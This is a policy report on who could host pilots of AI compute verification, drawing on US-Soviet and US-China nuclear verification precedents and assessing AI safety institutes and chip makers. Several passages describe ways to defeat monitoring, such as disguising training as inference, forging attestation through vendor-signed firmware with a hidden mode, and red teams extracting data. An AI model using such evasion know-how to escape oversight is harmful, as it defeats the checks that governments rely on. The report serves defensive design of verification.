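The Los Angeles Times, in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, described the arrangements shortly before the first explosion. The Nevada test cost $25 million, and 45 Soviet personnel worked at the site. The rules filled 105 pages. Americans could enter the fenced area around the Soviet trailers only by invitation, and each side could search the other's belongings. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates belonging to three Americans. The US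 government called this a misunderstanding, and the three did not go back. The experiment continued, probably in part because the rules already provided for searches.

On the day of the second explosion, President Reagan announced that the tests had shown the American method to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). He was judging his own side's preferred method, before there had been much time to study the results. A better sign of success came in 1990, when the treaty was finally ready for ratification. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment and the talks that followed with making this possible.

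Neither the American nor the Soviet host was neutral. Each had built weapons to use against the other, and the Americans carried out six nuclear tests of their own while the Soviet team was in Nevada. The hosts were acceptable because each side received the same access that it gave, brought its own instruments and was trying to answer a narrow question that both governments had asked it to answer. The work ended after two explosions, as planned.

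### Russia and the Trilateral Initiative

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, American officials worried about the security of its nuclear materials. The US government paid for security improvements, and its three weapons laboratories began working directly with Russian weapons institutes. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recalls this period in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* and recommends beginning such exchanges with scientific research because it builds trust. Russia's laboratories were acceptable partners because both governments feared the same danger, and American money gave the Russian institutes another reason to take part.

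The Trilateral Initiative used these relationships to work on a harder problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how international inspectors could monitor plutonium from weapons programmes, including plutonium in classified forms. They held 98 joint events, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference summary.

Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, describes two choices that made the task manageable. The experts decided to confirm that an item contained weapons-grade plutonium but not that it was a warhead or a warhead component, because proving that would have raised far more security problems. To decide how much cheating mattered, they assumed that diverting about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change, and they used this figure to work out how many items to sample. An AI pilot needs a similar figure.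 One per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster is 1,000 chips. Before engineers choose a sample size, governments should say whether hiding that many chips would worry them.

The final report in 2002 found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. Shea attributes the initiative's end to politics. The Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that included it, and the Putin administration was less interested than its predecessor. The two governments declared the work a success and closed it. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), which reports from a seminar in Vienna, notes that the agreements to put the work into practice never followed.

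Shea led the work and regretted its end, but acknowledged at the seminar that the parties had not settled how one of them could authenticate equipment without making the others trust it less. This is a serious problem because whoever takes a device apart to check it could also alter it. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) later worked on information barriers too, with a state that has no nuclear weapons.

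Work on the AVNG continued after 2002. VNIIEF built a version in Sarov under contract with Los Alamos, according to *Reference material manufacture and certification for the AVNG*. In June 2009, VNIIEF demonstrated the machine to a joint US-Russian audience, using several plutonium sources of more than a kilogram each. The mass threshold was 2 kilograms.

The three parties' experts had begun work in December 1997, so the Russian machine took more than eleven years to reach a demonstration. Luke says this was much too long. The American and Russian engineers met twice a year at first and spoke every month, but many people left during the project and their replacements had to catch up. Luke says budgets and policymakers also caused delays. AI hardware would go through several generations in that time, so a joint AI pilot should start with equipment that already exists and set a deadline.

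A laboratory can also do good technical work without creating any demand for it. Luke reports success in designing a system with a potential adversary, but no agreement required the system. Before paying for a similar project in AI, a funder should find out which government office wants the result and how that office would use it.

### The exchange with China

American weapons laboratories received Chinese scientists from the 1970s onwards, and a formal exchange began after the State Department requested one in July 1994. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), written by Sandia's project manager for China, describes its rules. Six US government bodies supervised the exchanges, but officials did not take part in them. Each side contributed its own work and equipment, and the US sent no money to China. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering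 Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons.

In the largest project, the two sides spent a week near Beijing in mid-1998 demonstrating how to protect and account for nuclear materials in a vault. The Chinese side provided the building, the nuclear material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied sensors, alarm displays and accounting software. Other work covered export controls and verification of the nuclear test ban. The vault demonstration was a better model for an AI pilot than a laboratory visit, because both sides had to make their equipment work together.

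American scientists proposed that the United States and China share seismic data from mining explosions, to help analysts distinguish them from nuclear tests. A Chinese institute that had run nuclear tests declined, in case the data helped others work out the size of its past tests. An AI company might refuse a simple power meter for a similar reason.

A scandal ended the exchange. In 1995, a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. A U.S. House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information. It issued a classified report in January 1999 and a public version in May. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker nonetheless calls Lee's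 security violations egregious.

The formal exchange probably did not leak the information in the informant's documents, because its workshops began only in 1996. Earlier visits are harder to rule out as the source. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* replies that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning. The physicist Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objects that the committee did not weigh the losses it alleged against the benefits of cooperation. The programme ended despite these arguments. In 2014, Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* reported on a proposal by the physicist Hui Zhang to resume it with less sensitive work.

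The US and China both used their contacts to learn about each other. Three of the five Americans who visited the Chinese nuclear test site in 1990 had links to intelligence analysis. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), information from such visits later helped the US estimate the size of China's nuclear explosions more precisely. A Chinese official would therefore have good reason to suspect that an American weapons laboratory hosting an AI pilot would also use it to collect intelligence.

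### What secrecy costs in practice

The bodies that supervised the China exchange initially limited it to nonproliferation and safeguards. Hecker says American scientists then lost touch with the Chinese weapons researchers they had got to know, and could not follow up on the scientific projects they had discussed. Supervision probably prevented some mistakes, but it also weakened the personal relationships that were supposed to make the exchange useful. A pilot would have a similar problem if a Chinese engineer helped write the test plan but could not attend the test.

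Rules on visitors can also make access one-sided. After American scientists had seen China's test site, a Chinese delegation asked in 1994 to visit the one in Nevada, and the Department of Energy refused. A funder should ask a laboratory to list in writing the areas, machines and documents a named foreign visitor could see, rather than accept a general statement that it welcomes international partners.

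Review before publication makes failures harder to publish than designs. Langner and colleagues, who included authors from both countries' weapons laboratories, published the AVNG's structure and several of its faults at a conference in Vienna. A red team's report is more sensitive, so the contract should list the kinds of information that reviewers may remove and set a time limit for the review.

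Classification also makes it hard for a host to defend itself. In March 1999, the New York Times reported on alleged spying at Los Alamos, more than two months before the public could read the Cox committee's report. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards, but the exchange had already suffered. If someone accused a foreign red team of stealing secrets, a weapons laboratory might not be able to publish the records that would clear it.

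### Using the unclassified parts of a laboratory

Supporters can reply that not every part of a weapons laboratory is secret. Los Alamos has had scientific facilities outside its secret areas since the Second World War. One, a particle accelerator for basic physics, received about 1,000 outside users a year. By the late 1980s these included scientists from several Chinese institutions, and some Chinese researchers had stayed for long periods. An open site on the edge of a weapons laboratory can therefore work for years, even with visitors from a rival state.

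A verification pilot would be harder to separate from the secret work. Physicists at the accelerator were studying atomic nuclei, whereas a red team would open servers, search for weaknesses and try to send data out unnoticed. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the laboratories' classified weapons systems are on closed networks but the unclassified systems around them are less isolated. An intrusion meant only to steal AI secrets could therefore look like spying on nuclear weapons. An approved attack by foreign engineers could cause the same confusion if it reached a system outside the pilot.

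A separate building with its own network would reduce this danger but would do less about the political risk. The Cox allegations concerned warhead secrets, but they ended an exchange that had mostly dealt with safeguards and verification. Someone in Congress could make a similar accusation about an AI pilot without showing that any information had passed between the two parts of the laboratory.

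The unclassified option is therefore good enough for a national pilot or one with close allies. For a pilot with Chinese participants, it is worth trying only if the work could move elsewhere at short notice. The pilot should own its equipment and keep copies of its unclassified records outside the laboratory.

### Building AI for national advantage

The weapons laboratories' role in AI has grown quickly. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado for national security research, according to CSIS, and Sandia is developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* describes a "pivotal race to gain advantage" and proposes using the laboratory's data, including weapons test results, to build frontier-class models for defence and research.

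The Department of Energy is also leading the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. In February 2026 it set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to work with companies. In October, 11 partners promised the consortium $2.4 billion worth of AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed.

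These connections could give a laboratory running a pilot access to current chips and to engineers who understand them, and even a very small share of the computing credits would cover many tests. However, the pledges are in-kind contributions to a science programme, so they would not pay a red team's salaries, and Wilkinson's report does not mention verification among the consortium's aims. The donors also include chip makers and AI companies whose products and data centres a verifier might have to examine. A laboratory that depended on them for its other AI work could find it awkward to publish a serious flaw.

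A laboratory that competes to build AI can't look neutral to the country it is competing against. Moving the pilot to another department would not change much, because Chinese officials would still see the same government and the same mission. U.S. officials would not see the China Academy of Engineering Physics as neutral either.

The 1988 experiment suggests a way around this. Two governments could run matching pilots, give each other equal access and bring their own instruments, so that neither has to trust the other's weapons laboratory as a judge. This would require more political will than either government has shown. Until then, evidence from an American weapons laboratory can persuade Washington and perhaps its allies, but probably not Beijing.

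### The proposal for a Department of Energy project

One recommendation in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is that, if the US government took control of developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, it should set up a verification project inside a Department of Energy laboratory. The government could then still choose an international agreement if continuing looked too dangerous. The paper suggests Sandia because it already works on remote sensing and verification. The project would adapt older methods, such as monitoring energy use and finding undeclared data centres, and develop new mechanisms for AI chips.

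Its staff would be outside the main AI project and would need less demanding security clearances. This is sensible because it would make hiring faster and work with allies easier. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that verification tools are less sensitive than powerful AI models and that engineers can develop them separately. That argument holds for a power meter but holds less well for a mechanism inside a chip.

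The government would also give Nvidia a defence contract to help develop the chip mechanisms, and could use the Defense Production Act to make the company prioritise the work. Nvidia knows its chips better than any laboratory does, so some cooperation is hard to avoid. But it would be very difficult to persuade China to accept a feature Nvidia built under compulsion for the US government as a shared verification tool. China would be more suspicious because some of the mechanisms under discussion began as ways to strengthen export controls against countries like it. The contract would also do little to enable verification on Chinese chips.

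The timetable is also uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one estimate that good prototypes of a flexible mechanism would take about 18 months of concentrated work, and another that developing and deploying such mechanisms might take several years. A project that waited for them would have little to offer if governments wanted an agreement next year, so power meters, seals and tamper-evident cabinets should come first.

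The proposal does not name a budget, a red team or an independent judge. Under it, one government would direct the AI project, pay for the verification tools and supply the test site. This arrangement would be acceptable for early engineering, and Luke also thinks countries should do a good deal of work on their own before designing equipment together. But it would not be a sound basis for telling another country that the equipment works.

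A narrower contract would make better use of Sandia. The laboratory could design seals and cabinets for one pilot, or join the red team for another and attack equipment it did not design. In either case, its engineers could work at a commercial or university data centre, so foreign participants would not have to enter a weapons laboratory.

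## Government AI safety and security institutes as hosts

The best-known government institutes that test advanced AI models are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AI companies already give both access to secret products, and a verification pilot in a company's data centre would need similar trust. However, the institutes have much less experience with chips and cables, and CAISI came under closer White House control in 2026.

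### The British institute

AISI grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It recruited technical staff from American AI companies and tests new models for dangerous capabilities. According to Milton, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos for safety testing. The Anthropic model marked a large advance in carrying out cyberattacks without human help. Being a government agency, even an American one, was evidently not enough to get the model. According to a separate IFP report on CAISI's funding, the US agency that defends critical infrastructure against such attacks still had no access weeks after the release.

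AISI has one team that attacks AI systems and another that studies how to make models behave as people intend. It also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. A pilot's red team would need both AI researchers and people who know how states break into computers, a combination few organisations have.

### The American centre

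CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and directed it towards national security risks and foreign AI. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it in October as "recently renamed". The main proposals for verification still use the name CAISI.

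The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In that announcement, NIST added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with current agreements. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. Experts from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

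All this work has a small budget. Congress allocated the centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, a figure members of the House repeat in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, for a total of about $15 million. There seems to be no published staff count, but the budget gives a rough upper limit. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for at most 43 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027.

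The pay cap on most federal employees makes it hard for the government to hire AI researchers. According to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), new PhDs who join AI companies frequently earn twice the cap, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Researchers who own shares in AI companies are even harder to hire. FAS suggests a new research centre, run by an outside organisation for the Commerce Department, that could pay more competitively. Recent centres of this type took about 18 months to establish, so a new one could not host a pilot next year.

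CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Lucid has given its European testbed 18 months, six times as long as Fall served. A funder should therefore get a pilot's terms in a signed contract rather than rely on a director's support.

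### Testing a model and checking a data centre

One of CAISI's partnerships illustrates what model testing involves. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 models on the questions, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. It keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. The tester needs access to a model and a reliable way to score its answers. The model's physical location does not matter, and the tester can repeat the test if the result looks odd.

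Checking a claim such as "this data centre ran only inference in November" means establishing what thousands of machines did over a month that can't be rerun. This takes people who can install power meters and network taps, read firmware, design tamper-evident cabinets and attack a chip physically. CAISI's forty model evaluations don't show that it could do this work. IFP says the US government lacks the technical expertise for verification and would have to get it from AI companies, chip designers and other partners.

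Some of the institutes' skills do carry over. Their researchers understand how training works, so they can invent ways to disguise it. They are also used to handling secret models and keeping their own tests secret from the companies they examine.

They would be most useful for one of the claims that Amodo suggests, that the model on a cluster is a specific one that has passed agreed tests. The check could work like this:

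1. The developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights. The fingerprint identifies the model without revealing it.
2. The institute tests the model and records the result next to the fingerprint.
3. In the data centre, attestation reports the fingerprint of the model that the servers have loaded.
4. The verifier compares the two.

An institute can carry out the second step today. Without the last two steps, its result applies to the file it received and may not apply to the model customers are using. CAISI's normal practice of testing versions without safeguards would also cause a mismatch when a company trains safeguards into the weights, because the tested and deployed models would have different fingerprints. The institute would have to test the deployed version as well.

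Work with a government institute can also be slow. CAISI and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark, DualChem, came out 20 months later. A verification pilot could take longer because it has more parts than a benchmark, and some of them need building permits.

### The demonstration by OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic

AISI has already taken part in one experiment close to verification. With Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, it showed that several organisations could inspect code together and then run it on private data from more than one of them, without revealing the data to each other. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, calls this mutual privacy, but the short account leaves out who supplied which data, what the code calculated and what each side learned from the answer. Without these details, the demonstration is evidence that the method can work,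 but it cannot support any particular claim about a model or a data centre.

It is easy to see why an institute would want such a method. Suppose it has written questions about biological weapons and wants to put them to an unreleased model. The company will not hand over the weights. The institute will not hand over the questions, because they may contain dangerous knowledge and because the company could train the model to pass. An exchange with mutual privacy could go as follows:

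1. Both sides read the program that will ask the questions and score the answers, and confirm that it releases only the score.
2. A server loads the program into a protected area of its chips and produces an attestation of what it has loaded.
3. Each side checks the attestation, then sends its data in encrypted form.
4. The server decrypts the data inside the protected area, runs the program and releases the score.

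Mutual privacy is similar to the information barrier that American and Russian laboratories designed for plutonium, except that both parties have information to protect. Harack thinks AI companies and institutes could use it at scale now. Outside testers can usually query a model but cannot examine its weights or training data, and Harack expects that mutual privacy would let companies safely give them more access.

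A test between hostile states would be much harder. Anthropic already had a working relationship with AISI, and neither had much reason to attack the other's side of the exchange. The protected area depends on confidential computing, which companies designed for commercial customers. Harack considers it good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

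Privacy also does not make the data genuine, since a prover could send a false log into a perfectly secure server and receive a clean result. Harack proposes that the prover's hardware create cryptographic commitments, similar to the fingerprints above, while the work is running. The prover would later bring the data to a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee, where the verifier could confirm that it matched the commitments. Harack expects a robust system to take a few years of research and engineering.

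AISI, OpenMined and Anthropic could get closer to real conditions sooner by repeating the exercise with a red team on each side. One team would try to extract the other party's data, and the second team would try to pass off false data as real.

### A consortium led by CAISI and industry

IFP wants CAISI to do much more than review other people's pilots. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which CAISI would lead jointly with industry and which would bring in philanthropic funders as well. The consortium would:

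- decide which properties of AI workloads it wants to be able to verify, and by when;
- plan the development of the tools and check that they are on schedule;
- give grants to technical teams;
- coordinate shared hardware for testing;
- run prize contests;
- fund and coordinate data centres that can run verifiable inference;
- advise the US government and give AI companies a place to discuss verification;
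- inform talks with other governments about possible agreements.

IFP accepts that philanthropists could set up such a body alone, under a single general manager, but gives three reasons to involve the government.

It is plausible that the leading AI companies may not work together closely unless the government leads. Employees of those companies addressed a July statement to the US government, and CAISI has agreements with several competitors. But each agreement covers the testing of one company's models, a much smaller commitment than letting a consortium put equipment in a data centre.

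IFP's second reason is that the government can say which claims an international agreement would need to verify. A consortium needs this information, since engineers could otherwise spend a year working on how to verify a claim that no diplomat needs verified. But officials could provide it as advisers without running the trials.

IFP expects government participation from the start to build confidence that the technology is viable. It probably would in Washington, where officials are more likely to trust tests that their colleagues attended, but it could reduce confidence in Beijing.

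The proposal also gives AIVEC too many jobs. AIVEC would choose the claims, pay the builders and arrange the test hardware. IFP suggests that AIVEC and CAISI might also judge the contests, though it offers a nonprofit or an expert panel as alternatives. It also lists CAISI as a possible contestant. AI companies would help lead AIVEC, which would decide what a verifier should be able to check about them, and they might favour claims that are easy to satisfy. IFP does want intelligence agencies and other expert attackers to red-team its proposed verifiable data centre. AIVEC could fix most of the remaining problem by having an outside body judge the contests and promising in advance to publish the results.

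CAISI's other duties would be harder to separate. IFP wants it to inform export control policy and to help American companies stop Chinese rivals from training on the outputs of American models. Both may be sensible jobs for a US agency, but they would mean asking Chinese engineers to trust a verification tool from an organisation that also works to limit their access to American technology.

CAISI's position in the Commerce Department is an advantage for a purely American pilot because the department also has the government's leading semiconductor experts and the bureau that administers export controls. CAISI could therefore find out early whether a foreign member of a red team needs a licence.

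### A verification team at AISI

Milton proposes a more gradual plan for Britain. AISI would begin by reviewing existing pilots, including Amodo's in Sheffield. It might also attack their AI components by trying to make training look like inference. Milton says AISI could do this without funding any outside group, and that the work could lead to the first public paper on such tools with a government collaborator.

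AISI would then ask AI developers which projects they most want. According to Milton, Anthropic and OpenAI have expressed interest in verification. Next, AISI would award a round of early grants to companies, nonprofits and universities, perhaps together with ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. A permanent team would do its own research, coordinate British groups and act as the contact for international discussions.

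The last stage, in 2027, is a series of joint experiments with industry and other governments. Milton suggests using data centres in Britain's AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for AI infrastructure, or national facilities such as the Isambard supercomputer. NCSC would provide expertise for the red team. Britain would also start talks among governments, companies and researchers on shared technical designs, and would press for verification to be a central topic at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

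Amodo, Milton's firm, could gain a free government review, a chance of grants and a larger market. A funder should be cautious about the proposal's more enthusiastic claims, such as that any new project would immediately lead the world. The field has fewer than a dozen projects, so leading it would be a modest achievement.

Still, reviewing existing pilots is a good idea whoever benefits. AISI did not build Amodo's equipment and would not depend on Amodo for money, so it would avoid the worst conflict of interest seen in the Gujarat audits. For the review to be worth much, AISI should choose its own attacks and be free to publish a bad result. It should also review at least one competitor, such as Lucid.

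AISI would become less independent in the later stages. Milton presents verification to ministers partly as a new British industry and a source of diplomatic influence. Once AISI had paid for British verification tools and promoted them abroad, it would have a reason to want them to pass. Another body should be evaluating them by then.

NCSC's role also needs a clear agreement. If its experts found a way to extract the signing key from a widely used AI chip, the builder would want to know so that it could repair the flaw, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the method for its own use. Foreign readers of a report that found no serious flaws would wonder whether one had been withheld. Before the test, the parties should agree in the contract who will be told about each flaw and how soon.

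Milton models the joint experiments on the one the United States and the Soviet Union held in 1988. That experiment's results mattered because each rival measured the other's explosion. If only Britain, its allies and some companies took part in 2027, the experiments would be more like Britain's mock inspections of its own sites.

### Dependence on companies

The institutes mostly see what companies agree to show them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It covers models and gives no one a right to enter a data centre.

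A pilot is vulnerable if it relies on access that a company could end after an embarrassing result. The operator should agree at the start to host the whole series of tests. It could keep the right to stop any test that endangers its service, but it should have to publish the reason.

The scheme may be less voluntary in practice. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, has privately rejected or pulled back some frontier models. VandeHei also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

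This episode illustrates why a government might want verification tools even at home, as well as the limits of those tools. A check that a cluster ran only inference would not have settled the matter, because a model doing research is also running inference.

### Control by governments

In the United States, intelligence officials now play a large part in model testing. Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

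CAISI still leads the unclassified evaluations, but it is now closer to the president's staff. Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it in about April 2026. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two people (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, according to ABC News, staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

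In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, however, CAISI requested public comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task (NIST, 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*). Its website also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out after the reported order.

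CAISI has continued to publish methods and at least one assessment of a Chinese product. If it cannot publish assessments of American products, it should not have the final say over whether a pilot's results are published. The administration has also declined to release important documents about the testing scheme, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

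AISI is part of the British government and also answers to ministers. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, when the government gave it a stronger focus on security. A British pilot should have the same written guarantee of publication, even if current ministers don't want to interfere, because they may have left office by the time the results arrive.

Close ties to government are less of a problem when the government is the audience. American officials who want to know whether a tool works might reasonably prefer a test by CAISI and the NSA, which could include classified attacks that no university could attempt, though the result might not persuade anyone else.

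### The international network and China

Involving several governments could reduce dependence on any one of them. The institutes already have a group for this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its early joint exercises compared methods of testing models, including in different languages. These exercises are useful practice in agreeing on a test plan across borders, but they cover only model testing.

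China was not among the founders. It has a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory launched in February 2025. The association links existing organisations and is not a single testing agency like AISI, so a foreign partner would need to find out which member could run a test and whether that member could speak for the government.

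IFP recommends that the network collaborate with China's institutes on verification techniques and on guidelines for the risks of automated AI research. There are some precedents for wider agreement. China and the United States both signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, and companies from both countries signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. However, these were promises that did not require anyone to admit inspectors to their facilities.

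Other countries also matter because American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power abroad, which IFP argues a verification system cannot ignore. The White House says that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced NVIDIA chips in Thailand. An institute in a country with such data centres could test tools on foreign customers' workloads without entering the United States or China. Singapore is the member that people most often suggest as neutral ground.

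Additional institutes make a result more convincing only if the government judging it thinks their tests are at least partly independent. In the earlier example, a sceptical government's belief that a tool was sound rose from 10 to 33 per cent after one pass in a demanding test. If three institutes run such tests and the government regards them as fully independent, three passes raise its belief to about 91 per cent. If it thinks all three used the same methods and would hide the same flaws, the three passes count as one and its belief stays at 33 per cent.

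Beijing would probably see tests by a group made up mostly of American allies as more like one test than several. CAISI's description of its job would reinforce that view. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties as including assessing the AI systems of adversaries and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A March presentation by NIST (2026) also listed tracking competition with China among the centre's main concerns.

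The network alone is therefore unlikely to produce a result that Beijing accepts. It could still prepare for parallel tests, in which each side builds and attacks its own copy of an open design. AISI, or another member with fewer duties related to US competition with China, could publish the design of a power meter, along with the test plan and the readings from a cluster running public models. A Chinese institute could run the same models on Chinese chips and exchange readings with AISI, including those from attacks that worked. If the two sets of readings differed, the engineers on both sides would have a specific problem to discuss.

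## Chip makers, cloud operators and AI developers as hosts

Companies that make AI chips, rent them out or use them to train models own most of what a realistic pilot needs, but they are also the companies a verifier would have to check. NVIDIA is best known for its chips, Amazon for its cloud service and OpenAI for its models, while Google and Huawei do all three. A pilot can hardly avoid working with at least one of them, so a funder mainly has to decide which jobs to give it.

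### What only these companies can supply

A pilot may need five things that are hard to get elsewhere:

- Signing keys and firmware. A chip will normally load only firmware that carries its maker's signature, so a university can't add an attestation feature to an NVIDIA chip without NVIDIA's help.
- Chip documentation. A red team planning a physical attack could otherwise spend months working out a layout that the maker has on file.
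- Current hardware. Security features differ between generations, and a flaw in an old chip may be absent from the new one.
- Realistic workloads. Developers have training code and customer traffic that outsiders can only imitate.
- Large sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are concerned with rules on the use of thousands of chips for several months. Lucid's testbed has sixteen chips.

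A power meter needs no keys or firmware, but a pilot run only on a small cluster will not show whether the meter works on a live service with a hundred thousand chips.

Companies could gain from taking part. Baker and colleagues point out that US export controls on chips block harmless uses along with military ones. If a seller could prove how a customer uses its chips, the US might be able to replace some bans with narrower rules, and the seller would earn more. That gives a chip maker a reason to help build verification tools, but also to want those tools to pass testing.

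### One attestation report, from chip to verifier

Suppose a verifier wants to know whether an NVIDIA chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. The details vary between generations, but the report takes roughly this route:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a private signing key, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. The verifier must trust NVIDIA not to keep a copy of the private key, and not to certify keys for chips that don't exist.
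2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries NVIDIA's signature and records a fingerprint of it. The verifier must trust the startup circuits, and trust NVIDIA not to sign a special version for a favoured customer.
3. The verifier sends a random number for the chip to include in its report, so that the operator can't reuse an old one. This step requires no further trust in NVIDIA.
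4. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint and its settings. The verifier must trust that the chip has no hidden mode that produces approved fingerprints while other firmware is running.
5. The verifier traces the certificate back to NVIDIA's master key and checks whether NVIDIA has withdrawn it. The verifier must trust NVIDIA to protect the master key and to withdraw certificates promptly when a chip's key leaks.
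6. The verifier compares the fingerprint with a list that NVIDIA publishes. The verifier must trust that the listed firmware does what NVIDIA says. Without the source code, a match proves only that NVIDIA approved it.

The verifier therefore relies on NVIDIA at every step except the third.

Even a perfect report on the chip would not show which program the chip was running, because the server's main processor loads the program. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips together with the protected virtual machine that controls them from the server. This fills an important gap, but it adds Intel to the companies that the verifier must trust, and much of NVIDIA's software remains in use. NVIDIA's terms, last changed in September 2026, define its Confidential Computing product as its attestation software used with its own driver and programming toolkit.

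A bank that rents chips can usually trust NVIDIA because the company would gain little by helping the cloud operator or another tenant cheat, but a government checking another government can't assume this.

The signatures may also have a more basic weakness. On 5 December 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether attestation is affected. If the weaknesses affect a signature scheme that chips use, someone might be able to forge a report without opening a chip. The companies said the newer American post-quantum standards are not affected.

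The two companies that know the details could be provers in a pilot, and they told the US government before they told the public. A Chinese verifier could reasonably give less weight to signed reports until more is known. Meanwhile, the people running a pilot should list the algorithm behind each signature and find out whether a firmware update could replace that algorithm, because one fixed in the chip's circuits might stay in use for as long as the chip does.

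### When the chip maker may be helping the cheat

Baker and colleagues want verification to work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. Such a state could direct collusion among a chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider that runs it and the developer that uses it, so the verifier has to treat all four as one opponent.

If the United States promised to reserve a data centre for inference and then decided to cheat, it could order NVIDIA to sign firmware with a hidden mode, a cloud provider to install it, and an AI developer to start a training run. The Chinese verifier would receive false reports with valid signatures from genuine chips, and nobody would have had to steal a key or break a cipher. The scheme wouldn't need help from the factories that make NVIDIA's chips, which are mostly in Taiwan, where Washington has less control.

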